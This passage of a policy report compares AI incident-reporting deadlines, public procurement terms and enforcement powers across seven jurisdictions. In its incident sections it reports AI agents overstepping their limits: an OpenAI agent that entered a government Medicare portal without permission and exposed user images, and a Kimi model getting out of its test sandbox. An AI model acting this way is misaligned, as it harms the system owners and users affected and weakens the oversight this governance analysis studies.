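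| India, cyber: CERT-In directions | Noticing the incident or learning of it from others | 6 hours | CERT-In | Overall statistics |
| Brazil, AI: PL 2338/2023, not yet law | A serious incident | A "reasonable" period, which the authority would set | The competent authority | Left to later rules |
| Brazil, data: ANPD Resolution 15/2024 | Knowledge that an incident affected personal data | 3 working days | ANPD and the people affected | ANPD can order publicity |
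| UAE, data: federal data law | Awareness of a personal data breach | Immediately, with details left to regulations not yet issued | The data office, now merged into the AI and Data Authority | No routine publication |
| EU, AI: Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| California, AI: SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
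| New York, AI: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by the office |

China's one-hour deadline applies to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks. Organisations under central government bodies have two hours, and everyone else has four. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause may report the basic facts first and has 24 hours to supply the rest. Officials then have between half an hour and an hour to pass the most serious reports up to the national agencies. In published answers to reporters, the CAC presented mandatory reporting as normal international practice, citing the United States, the EU, Australia and India, but China's deadlines are among the shortest anywhere.

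The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into numbers:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

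A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. A cyberattack may still be spreading, while it often takes time to establish that a model contributed to a death. The developer has to report if it reasonably suspects a causal link, even without being certain.

New York requires faster reporting than California but uses similar definitions. Its 72-hour reporting duty will apply to large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (김, 2026, *중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*). When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said the 72 hours would start when a company determined that an incident had occurred. A company that investigates slowly could therefore report long after it first suspected a problem and still be on time.

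The UAE's free zones have their own data-breach rules. Companies in Abu Dhabi Global Market generally have 72 hours to report a breach, while those in the Dubai International Financial Centre must notify the commissioner as soon as practicable. Neither rule applies to an AI incident that involves no personal data.

### When the Korean clock should start

South Korea's August 2026 draft would give developers 24 hours to file a first report, then seven days from that report to describe their initial response and 15 days from it to report the results. The 2025 draft had required a single report within seven days. The ministry does not appear to have adopted a final text, and ZDNet Korea mentioned none in its mid-November overview of frontier AI rules.

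BSA objects that the draft does not specify whether the 24 hours begin when a company first suspects an incident, reasonably believes that one has happened, or confirms it. It wants the period to start only on confirmation, and it wants a longer first deadline, closer to the 15 days in California and in Article 73 of the EU Act. Article 73 covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, so the Code of Practice is a better comparison for a frontier model. The Code allows five days to report a major cyberattack, which is considerably longer than 24 hours but much shorter than the 15 days BSA cites.

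Starting the reporting deadline only when a company confirms an incident would be a mistake. It would give companies a reason to leave investigations open, and officials would not learn of an incident while other potential victims could still protect themselves. The ministry could ask for a brief report within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion and let the company withdraw it if the suspicion proved wrong. China's two-stage report works in much the same way. BSA makes a stronger case when it asks the ministry to specify whether the developer or the deployer must report, and to excuse a company that could not reasonably have known about an incident.

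### The Medicare breach under each clock

The table assumes that the portal belonged to a government agency in the jurisdiction concerned. It also assumes that OpenAI learned of the breach on 31 August, the latest date consistent with its account, and that the agency learned of it from OpenAI on 10 September.

| Location of the portal | Would the agency have to report? | Would OpenAI have to report? |
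|---|---|---|
| China | Probably not, unless the files were sensitive enough to reach a reportable grade. If so, within 1 or 2 hours on 10 September | Probably not, because the harmed network was not its own |
| South Korea | Probably, to the National Intelligence Service, which handles intrusions into public bodies | Not under the rules now in force. Under the draft, by 1 September to the ministry, if the model and the incident both qualified |
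| India | Yes, to CERT-In within 6 hours | Probably, to CERT-In within 6 hours, so by 1 September at the latest |
| Brazil | Probably, to the federal government's incident response team | No. The AI duty is not yet law, and no personal data was involved |
| UAE | Not under the data law, although government security policies may require it | No |
| EU | Only if the incident was significant under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. If so, a first warning by 11 September to the national response team or authority | Arguably, by 5 September to the AI Office, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
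| United States | Yes for a federal agency, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA within one hour | Probably not in California; New York's law had not taken effect |

India has the strongest legal basis for requiring a report from OpenAI. Its directions apply to service providers, companies and government bodies that notice a listed incident, and CERT-In has explained that when an incident affects several parties, any of them that notices it must report it. The text does not limit this duty to incidents on a company's own network, and OpenAI offers its services to millions of people in India. OpenAI could still argue that the directions were meant for victims, or that they do not apply to a company abroad.

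In the EU, the outcome depends on whether the breach was "serious". OpenAI could point out that the files contained no patient records. The AI Office could reply that an agent had entered a government system without permission, and that the next one might open more sensitive files. If the five-day deadline applied, a report on 10 September would have been late even if OpenAI had learned of the breach on 31 August.

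California's rules actually apply to OpenAI, because the company is based there. Nobody was killed or injured, and opening statistical files is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had nothing to report, unless the agent also deceived it in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk. If the breach had qualified, a report on 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the breach on or after 26 August.

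Different reporting rules apply if an incident involves personal data. 민 reports that OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users outside the service. In Brazil, OpenAI would have to report such a leak to ANPD within three working days if it created a relevant risk for the people affected. In China, a leak affecting 53 people would fall far below the personal-data threshold for a cyber report.

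### Following up

A first report is usually incomplete, so the later ones matter more for learning what went wrong. China requires operators, within 30 days of resolving an incident, to submit a full analysis of its causes, the actual harm, who was responsible and what the operator learned. Signatories of the EU Code update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

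South Korea's draft gives much less time. A company would have to describe its initial response within 7 days of its first report and submit final results within 15 days. By then it would have to identify the cause, measure the damage, remove any remaining risk and plan how to prevent a recurrence. BSA reasonably objects that this may be impossible. Finding out why a model ignored its limits may take weeks of experiments, whereas engineers can often trace an ordinary software fault to a line of code.

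BSA would replace the 15 days with "as soon as practicable", which would make it hard for officials to insist on a final report. The EU's schedule solves the same problem better, because regular updates keep the company under some pressure while it looks for the cause. BSA also asks the ministry to accept existing incident procedures, such as those based on the American NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. This would avoid duplicate work on security incidents, as long as the company also examined the model's behaviour.

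### India's incident database

India plans to collect reports of AI incidents in a national database. A government subcommittee proposed the database in a draft report in January 2025. Public bodies using AI would contribute reports, and private companies would do so voluntarily. The subcommittee wanted the database to focus on reducing harm rather than finding fault. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 kept the proposal, but the database does not appear to be operating yet.

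Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene found in 2025 that India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data laws do not properly cover AI failures such as biased decisions or a gradual loss of accuracy. They have also proposed a common format for AI incident records so that officials could combine reports from different sectors.

Officials could use a voluntary database to find new kinds of failure, but not to compare companies or estimate how common failures are. If one bank reports 40 incidents and another reports none, the first may just have better monitoring. India could require frontier developers to report unauthorised actions by AI agents and leave other reporting voluntary.

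### What Australia decided

Australia has gone further than the jurisdictions compared here in responding to a breach by an AI agent. After OpenAI's disclosure, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* also reports that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government.

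In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The plan includes:

- mandatory reporting by AI companies of cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour";
- a regulator that can evaluate models independently and enforce significant penalties;
- possible criminal offences for serious misconduct, including one of failing to prevent harm;
- clearer rules on how government agencies themselves report and escalate incidents.

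The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not settled the reporting deadline, and it had not released the full review when it announced the plan. According to HeadTopics, companies would have to inform affected parties within a fixed period, and those that reported in time could expect some protection from penalties. China's measures also allow leniency for operators that took appropriate precautions and reported properly.

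The term "misaligned behaviour" could make the Australian law more useful than California's, because it might cover an agent that exceeds its instructions without hurting anyone. But it could also cover almost any unwanted action, such as a coding agent editing the wrong file, and a regulator could receive thousands of such reports a day. The bill will need a narrower test, such as whether the agent entered a system without permission, evaded monitoring or obtained resources it was not allowed to have.

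The government's own record shows that a deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. Its reports to the privacy regulator have been much slower. An audit found that of 165 data breaches it notified between the 2018–19 and 2024–25 financial years, 117 reached the regulator at least 50 days after Services Australia became aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

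### Late discovery and near misses

If the reporting deadline runs only from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet. Shortening the deadline does not solve this. In the Medicare case, cutting it from 15 days to 24 hours would have brought the report forward by at most two weeks, while at least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A regulator could require developers to check agents' actions for unauthorised access within, say, seven days. OpenAI would then have had to check this agent's work by 25 June. A developer that ran proper checks and still missed the breach should have a defence, since no monitoring system catches everything.

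Definitions that require actual harm also leave out useful evidence from events that harm nobody. For example, other developers can learn from the Chinese model Kimi K3 getting out of its sandbox during a test, even if it injured nobody. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm occurs, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. Among the rules compared here, California's category for deceptive models comes closest to covering hazards. Brazil's bill would also cover serious security incidents that put life or physical safety at risk, even if nobody is hurt.

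Aviation has a workable model for reporting near misses. American pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not penalize an unintentional violation. An AI safety institute could collect hazard reports on similar terms, while developers would still report serious incidents to the regulator within hours or days. The protection should cover only unintentional failures, or developers could use it to excuse risks they knowingly took.

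### Reports that stop at the border

Each of these systems sends reports to authorities in its own jurisdiction. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, but it has no duty to warn a foreign agency whose website an AI agent has entered. A report to the EU's AI Office would not automatically reach the Australian or Brazilian government. This is a particular problem for India, Brazil and the UAE, because the developers most likely to discover a breach by a frontier model are based elsewhere.

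Governments would find it difficult to share full incident reports, which may contain trade secrets, security weaknesses or details that an intelligence service could exploit. China and the United States are unlikely to exchange them freely. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The framework would make records easier to compare, but governments would still have to decide to send them.

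A direct duty to warn the victim would be simpler. If an agent enters a system without permission, the developer should have to tell the system's owner and the national computer emergency response team of the country concerned, wherever they are. The warning could be limited to the time of access, the files affected and how to fix the vulnerability. California could add this duty to its law without an international agreement. Many leading developers are based there, so the duty would protect agencies even in countries that have no AI incident law.

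## Selling AI to a government

A ministry can impose a safety condition on an AI supplier without a new law, because the supplier agrees to it in the contract. If an Indian ministry wants testers to make 500 jailbreak attempts in Hindi before it accepts a chatbot, it can require this in the tender, turn away bidders that refuse, and hold back the last payment until it has the results. If the supplier later breaks a promise, the ministry can end the contract or claim damages.

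A contract binds only companies that sell to the government, and usually covers only the product they deliver. A developer could sell a restricted version of its model to a ministry and a much less restricted one to everyone else. Buyers also tend to protect themselves first. A tax office worries that a chatbot will leak tax returns or invent a rule, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen.

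Suppose an American developer offers the same general-purpose model to a government department in each of the seven jurisdictions, to answer citizens' questions about benefits. The model runs in commercial data centres in all of them except China, where it has no filing number.

### Who may bid

The developer's bid fails first in China. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency in October 2025, tell government departments to use only filed, market-tested models for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. The guidelines are presented as a basic reference, so they are not a legal ban, but a chatbot for the public would need a filing under the Interim Measures anyway.

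The rule is looser for specialised work, such as supporting law enforcement or predicting market risks. Departments may train their own models on expert data for these tasks, and the sentence about filed models does not cover them. A department could therefore start from an open-weight model that nobody has filed. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025), a voluntary guide to government AI projects, recommends filed models for all such work, and its sample contract has a blank for the filing number.

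Under the guidelines, county governments should also, in principle, use the models of the government above them rather than build their own. A province that buys a model for all its counties can demand more from a supplier than a single county could, but any weakness in that model then affects the whole province.

Indian ministries must normally buy through an online portal, the Government e-Marketplace, when it offers what they need. The main hurdle for sellers is the Make in India purchasing order, which sorts suppliers by local content, the share of a product's value added in India. Class-I suppliers have at least 50% and Class-II at least 20%. Suppliers below 20% can generally bid only in global tenders, which ministries normally cannot hold for purchases under 2 billion rupees.

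In India, licence fees paid abroad do not count as local content. If a contract is worth 100 million rupees and 70 million of that goes to the American developer, local content is 30% and the bidder is Class-II. If 85 million goes abroad, local content is 15% and the bidder is excluded from ordinary tenders, regardless of its safety test results. Since 2020 India has also required bidders from countries that share a land border with it, including China, to register and pass a security screening, though in early 2026 the government was considering easing this requirement.

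South Korea gives products an advantage in public purchasing if they use AI. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, describes support for public-sector adoption as one aim of the amendment that parliament passed in December 2025. Article 16(3) now directs public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy. Under the draft decree of May 2026, a product qualifies if the Korea Artificial Intelligence Promotion Association, an industry body established under the Act, confirms that it uses AI technology, or if the science ministry adds it by notice. Shin & Kim expect the association's confirmation, which does not assess safety, to become a key requirement in public purchasing.

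Older provisions of South Korea's Basic Act are more useful for procurement. They require public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to products that have passed voluntary safety certification or undergone an impact assessment. Parliament could add a similar preference for models whose developers have submitted an Article 32 safety file.

Brazil's general procurement law of 2021 has no special eligibility test for AI. In the UAE, a federal decree-law of 2023 governs federal purchasing, and the emirates have their own rules. Under the national in-country value programme, many buyers also give bidders credit for what the bidders spend in the UAE. Our developer can bid in both countries, although Dubai would require it to have the Dubai AI Seal.

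### What local origin is worth

Since 1 January 2026, Chinese government buyers have deducted 20% from the price of domestic products when they compare bids. If a foreign product costs 100 yuan and a domestic one 124, the buyer treats the domestic price as 99.2 yuan, so the domestic product wins on price, though the government still pays 124. According to China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"*, a domestic product can cost up to 25% more than a foreign one before it loses on price, because 125 yuan less 20% is 100 yuan.

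India's preference costs the buyer less. If the lowest bid is 100 rupees and comes from a supplier that is not Class-I, a Class-I supplier that bid up to 120 rupees may win all or part of the order, but only by matching the 100. Brazilian law allows a preference margin of up to 10% for domestic goods and services, or up to 20% for those that result from technological development in Brazil. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells US agencies to maximise their use of American AI but sets no percentage.

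China's preference for domestic goods fits AI badly. The State Council's notice of September 2025 excludes intangible assets, which appear to include computer software. For mixed purchases, a supplier gets the deduction only if domestic goods make up at least 80% of its total costs. Shanghai's finance bureau counts services in the total but not towards the 80%.

Suppose two bidders each have costs of 10 million yuan. One spends 8.5 million on domestic servers and the rest on a simple chatbot. The servers make up 85% of its costs, so it gets 20% off its whole price, including the chatbot. The other spends 5 million on the same kind of servers and 5 million on engineers who adapt and test the model. Its servers make up only 50% of its costs, so it gets no discount. The formula therefore puts a bidder that spends more on testing at a disadvantage.

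It is also unclear what makes a model domestic. Nobody has said whether a foreign open-weight model that a company fine-tunes in China counts as produced there. In August 2026, Henan province's procurement site published a bid for an educational AI agent platform. The bid's form lists the large model as a key component produced in China and gives the domestic share of component costs as 100%. The ministries have up to five years to set the component rules for each type of product, and until they do, bidders may leave the component fields blank. Once a bidder submits a proper declaration, the buyer may not ask for more proof.

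False declarations can lead to penalties, and buyers must publish the winner's declaration, so a losing competitor can challenge it. The finance and industry ministries allow officials to have accounting firms check declarations. They also insist on equal treatment for foreign-owned companies whose products meet the standard. These rules concern only where a product comes from, so a domestic model that readily writes malware gets the same 20% preference as one that refuses.

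### Security review and hosting

South Korean public bodies have generally had to choose cloud services certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program, which has three tiers. Since 2023 the lowest tier has allowed software-based separation between government and commercial customers, while the higher tiers have required physical separation. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services obtained certification at the lowest tier between December 2024 and April 2025. Our developer could therefore run its benefits chatbot on one of their Korean services if the department classed the system as low-sensitivity. It could not use those services for a more sensitive system, even with the same model.

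The certificate covers the cloud rather than the model. On 21 July 2026, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues introduced a bill that would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, control which systems the AI can access, and block leaks of public data, 안 reports. The worry about leaks is well founded, since BizHankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026) describes a leak of personal information and business ideas from a start-up programme run by a government ministry.

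The bill was still at an early stage when 안 wrote in August. Its access controls would be its most useful provision for frontier risk, as long as reviewers test whether the controls stop an agent. Reviewing only passwords and encryption would not show that.

Chinese buyers can be much stricter. In a February 2026 tender, Shanghai's Putuo district sought a shared AI platform for at least 50 departments and 1,000 users. The platform had to run on the government cloud and in a *xinchuang* environment, one built on domestic chips, operating systems and databases. It also had to meet level three of China's cybersecurity protection scheme, and outside laboratories had to test the software, its security and its encryption. For the software used to build applications, the district also asked for SOC 2 reports, an American form of security audit. It did not ask for any test of whether a model could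 help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

India's IT ministry approves cloud providers for government use after an audit and requires them to keep government data in the country. A 2021 Brazilian federal instruction sets security requirements for government cloud services and requires certain restricted data to stay in Brazil. Cloud providers that serve the Dubai government need a certificate from the Dubai Electronic Security Center, whose rules also favour hosting in the UAE. An American developer can meet all of these requirements by using an approved data centre in each country.

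Local hosting protects confidential data from foreign courts and makes an audit easier, but it might increase one frontier risk, the theft of model weights. If a developer has to copy its weights to a data centre in each country, thieves have more places to steal them from. A buyer that insists on local hosting should ask how the supplier protects the weights there.

### What the contract adds

Contracts can make recommendations binding. China's national standard on generative AI services, for instance, is voluntary, but if a supplier promises to repeat its safety assessment after every important update, the buyer can enforce the promise. The Beijing lawyers' guide recommends this promise, along with regular checks for backdoors, processing all data in mainland China, and separating the computers that train the model from those that answer users. It also recommends that suppliers and buyers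 report risks to national security or the public interest within 24 hours, a deadline already in Chinese data regulations. Few of the other terms are legally required without a contract.

The sample contract also lets the government hire another company if the supplier closes or can no longer support the model, and the original supplier must then hand over the work. The parties set the acceptance criteria themselves, so a department could add a test for dangerous capabilities, but the template does not include one.

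American agencies have more detailed instructions. Memorandum M-25-22 directs them to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid being locked into one supplier. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. High-impact AI includes systems that decide who gets a benefit. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires suppliers of language models to commit to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to provide documents such as a model card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model. National security systems are largely outside these rules.

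China and the United States both use government purchasing to influence how models answer political questions, though they want different answers. A model card may well report tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but none of the three memoranda sets a level of risk at which an agency should refuse to buy.

A government can also use its buying power to remove a safeguard. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute went to court. A smaller supplier with one large government customer might have given in.

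The EU's model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, are voluntary. One version is for high-risk AI and closely follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight, while a lighter version is for other systems. Both leave matters such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract. Our benefits chatbot would probably need the high-risk version if it decides claims, but only the lighter one if it just answers questions. Neither version needs many terms on frontier risk, because the Act already requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it on behalf of all customers.

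Brazil's bill would place duties on public bodies that buy AI. *Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) would ban them from illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring and classify systems that decide eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Under Article 21 of this first text, a public body would have to hold a public consultation before using a high-risk system, disclose test results, log who used it and why, and offer citizens an explanation and human review. It would have to stop using a system whose risks it could not substantially reduce. The Senate's later version is similar. These duties would help a citizen wrongly refused a benefit by a system, but like the bill's impact assessments, they depend on how a system is used rather than what it can do.

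### After the award

The Putuo tender shows how much control a buyer keeps through payment. The district pays 40% after signing, another 40% after a first inspection and the rest after final acceptance, which follows at least two months of trial operation. During the free maintenance period, the supplier must repair faults within four hours. If the district made a test for dangerous capabilities part of final acceptance, the supplier would have a strong incentive to pass it.

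But Putuo is buying a gateway that gives departments access to many models, and administrators can add models and versions later. The outside laboratories test the platform before acceptance. Under the tender, a model added a year later needs only a new entry in the settings. The platform must include tools for evaluating models, but the tender lists measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of relevant items that a model finds).

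China's national guidelines cover this period better. They call for testing before launch, then real-time monitoring of accuracy, security and risks, regular audits of the logs, and defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model. They also call for human review of the output of services for the public, and treat the model as an assistant to officials. These are sensible controls on how a department uses AI, but they would reveal little about a dangerous ability that civil servants have no reason to use.

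In its *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), South Korea's presidential AI council (국가인공지능전략위원회) describes the country's security schemes as mostly one-off, static inspections. Reported intrusions rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, and hackers got into the government's administrative network. The council wants to let ethical hackers continuously look for and report weaknesses. A ministry could extend the same invitation to people who find ways round a government chatbot's safeguards. It would also need someone to act on the reports, perhaps its chief AI officer. Korea's AI action plan for 2026–2028 describes a council on which these officers, who hold vice-ministerial rank, represent their ministries.

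Three contract terms would fill most of the gaps in these arrangements. The supplier would have to disclose its frontier-risk test results for the exact version it delivers, tell the buyer before changing the model, and report any serious incident involving that model, even if it happened at another customer. Under the third term, a government that used OpenAI's models could have learned of the Australian Medicare breach in August, when OpenAI did.

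### One model, seven buyers

The table follows the American developer's benefits chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot only answers questions.

| Buyer | Result | What decides it | Do the purchase conditions address frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fails | No filing number | No; they cover content, secrecy, security and origin |
| South Korea | Qualifies for less sensitive systems | The cloud provider's certificate | No; the July bill could limit what agents can reach |
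| India | Qualifies if enough of the value is Indian | Local content of at least 20%, and hosting in India | No; they cover origin, security and data location |
| Brazil | Can qualify | Price, general purchasing law and data location | No; the bill adds duties for high-risk uses |
| UAE | Can qualify | Approved hosting, local spending and, in Dubai, the AI Seal | No |
| EU | Can qualify | The buyer's own clauses | Barely; the AI Act does so directly |
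| US federal government | Can qualify | Security approval, documents and neutrality terms | Only through whatever the documents disclose |

Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, is on China's filed list, but a US federal agency told to favour American AI would find it hard to justify choosing it. An Indian company that runs Qwen on rented Indian servers pays no licence fee abroad because the weights are free, so on paper it could be a Class-I supplier and get preference over a rival selling an American model. The land-border rule mainly concerns who the bidder is, so it might not cover free software that the bidder downloaded.

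The American model might be safer or more dangerous than Qwen. None of these results depends on which.

### The terms attached to American chips

The strictest conditions on frontier AI in the UAE came from the US government, which controls the country's supply of chips. In May 2025 the two countries announced an AI partnership and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE committed to align its national security regulations more closely with US regulations, including strong protections against the diversion of American technology. In November the US Commerce Department authorised the export to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that G42 met rigorous security and reporting requirements.

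The governments have not published the full terms. The terms' known purpose is to keep chips, and access to them, away from China and other unauthorised users. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

These terms address part of frontier risk, since good physical security and checks on customers make it harder for a hostile group to steal a model or train one in secret. But even at 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 35,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, and no published term requires G42 to test the models it trains on them for dangerous capabilities. The United States can refuse the next licence, which gives it more influence over an Emirati developer than any Emirati regulator has. It has used that influence for its own security, and could trade the conditions away in a later deal.

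### Public money for national models

Governments also pay companies to build or use models, and can attach conditions to the money, but some subsidies have few conditions that concern safety. For example, Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area refunds half the cost of a contract for using an AI model, up to 5 million yuan. The eligibility rules cover where the buyer operates, its legal record, how much it spends and whether it is independent of the model's provider.

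India's government subsidises up to 40% of the cost of GPUs for eligible start-ups and researchers. The known conditions of these grants mainly concern the project, its progress and the use of computing located in India. The government promised Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If each chip performed a realistic 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 in that time, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. India could make a safety evaluation a condition of such a grant long before parliament passes an AI law.

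South Korea offers the biggest opportunity. Its science ministry plans a 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme to build a frontier model, starting in March 2027. The ministry will choose a lead developer by competitive tender once parliament approves the budget, and will combine state equity with private money, Reuters reports. Single companies, consortiums and special-purpose companies can all apply.

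The programme is separate from the competition for home-grown models that the government launched in June 2025. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage are competing for two final places in that competition, which aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung says the gap has widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Critics complain that the ministry put both projects into one budget plan. Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.85 trillion is for GPUs, but the ministry has no specific plan yet for distributing them.

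Neither account mentions a safety condition. The ministry may still add one to the tender, and it should, because the money could pay for a model that South Korean law treats as potentially dangerous. The GPU budget is larger than the science minister's July estimate of the hardware cost of a model comparable to Mythos, so the model's training compute could well pass 10^26 FLOP.

The developer might then have to submit an Article 32 safety file to the ministry that had chosen it, supplied its chips and staked its reputation on the result. The state would also own part of the project. Ministry officials would find it awkward to tell the developer to delay a launch. South Korea's AI safety institute could test the model instead, but it is part of a research institute that the same ministry oversees, so an outside panel should see the results too.

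Public funding lets the ministry act before the model exists, which Article 32 does not. The ministry could release the GPUs in stages and require the developer to pass a security check before training begins, then a test for dangerous capabilities before the last stage and again before publishing any weights. These conditions would be easy to draft because the existing competition's application guidelines already let the government adjust or suspend support if the budget changes. The new tender could let it do the same if the model fails a safety test.

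## Facing inspection, orders and fines

If a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year breaks the rules on frontier models, the European Commission can fine it up to $600 million, while South Korea's science ministry can fine it 30 million won, about $22,400. Regulators can also demand information, inspect a company, order it to correct a fault and, in some countries, take its service off the market, so comparing fines alone understates the strength of the Korean regime.

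### From a request for information to removal

| Jurisdiction | Information and inspection | Corrective order | Suspension or removal | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents on request; access to the model for testing | Yes | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| China | Providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms | Yes | Regulator can suspend a service, have a foreign one blocked or withhold a filing number | No |
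| South Korea | Data on demand; on-site inspection | Yes | Order to stop a violation; unclear whether it can cover a whole service | Not under the Act, but usually during the grace period |
| India | CERT-In can demand information about cyber incidents | CERT-In can issue directions | Government can block services on security or public-order grounds | No |
| Brazil | Data protection authority, for personal data; the AI bill would add more | Same | Same | No |
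| UAE | Sector and free-zone regulators, within their fields | Same | Depends on the sector or zone | Depends on the rule |
| US (California) | No special inspection power | None in the frontier law | None in the frontier law | No |

The EU has the most complete powers over frontier models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and, if they do not settle whether the developer complies, test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then demand safeguards or have the model withdrawn. These articles do not mention searches of a company's offices, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for refusing access or giving a misleading answer.

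These powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026), but models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The powers may therefore not apply to the developer's older models for another eight months.

In South Korea, the ministry can open an investigation if it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that officials can then inspect business records on site and compel a company to hand over data. If they confirm a violation, they can order the company to stop it and correct it.

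Lawyers describe the ministry's power to stop a violation differently. Cooley writes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, whereas Future of Privacy Forum mentions only halting the practice that breaks the law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* refers to "suspension or corrective orders" without specifying what officials could suspend. If a developer has not submitted its Article 32 safety file, the ministry could take its chatbot offline on Cooley's reading, but on the narrower reading the developer could comply by sending the file while the chatbot stays online.

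Article 40 covers measures needed to stop or correct a violation, which fits the narrower reading better. But Article 32 requires developers to reduce risks, and the ministry could argue that a dangerous model violates that duty for as long as it runs. The ministry should settle which reading applies before it needs the power in an emergency.

California has no comparable sequence. Its attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt. The frontier law does not let officials inspect the developer's offices or order a model off the market.

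Brazil's bill would give officials more ways to act early. In the 2023 text that AGORA reproduces, the authority could reclassify a system as high-risk after notifying the company, and order an impact assessment to support an investigation. A company that submitted a fraudulent or incomplete preliminary assessment could also face penalties.

### What the invented developer could owe

The table compares the highest fines under the rules closest to frontier AI with those under data protection law. The last column shows how long the developer takes to earn worldwide revenue equal to the AI or cyber fine.

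| Jurisdiction | AI or cyber rule | Maximum | Data protection maximum | Revenue time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million (3%) | $800 million (4%) | 11 days |
| Brazil | Senate's AI bill, not yet law | $8.9 million per infraction, or less | $8.9 million per infraction, or less | Under 4 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No general data protection fine | 26 to 79 minutes |
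| China | Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | $1 billion (5%), if worldwide revenue counts | 38 minutes |
| California | SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Fines per violation, with no overall limit | 26 minutes |
| India | Disobeying CERT-In | 10 million rupees ($110,000) | 2.5 billion rupees ($28 million), from May 2027 | 3 minutes |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 30 million won ($22,400) | $2 billion (10%), if worldwide revenue counts | 35 seconds |
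| UAE | No general AI fine | None | Federal fines not yet set; up to $28 million in Abu Dhabi Global Market | Not applicable |

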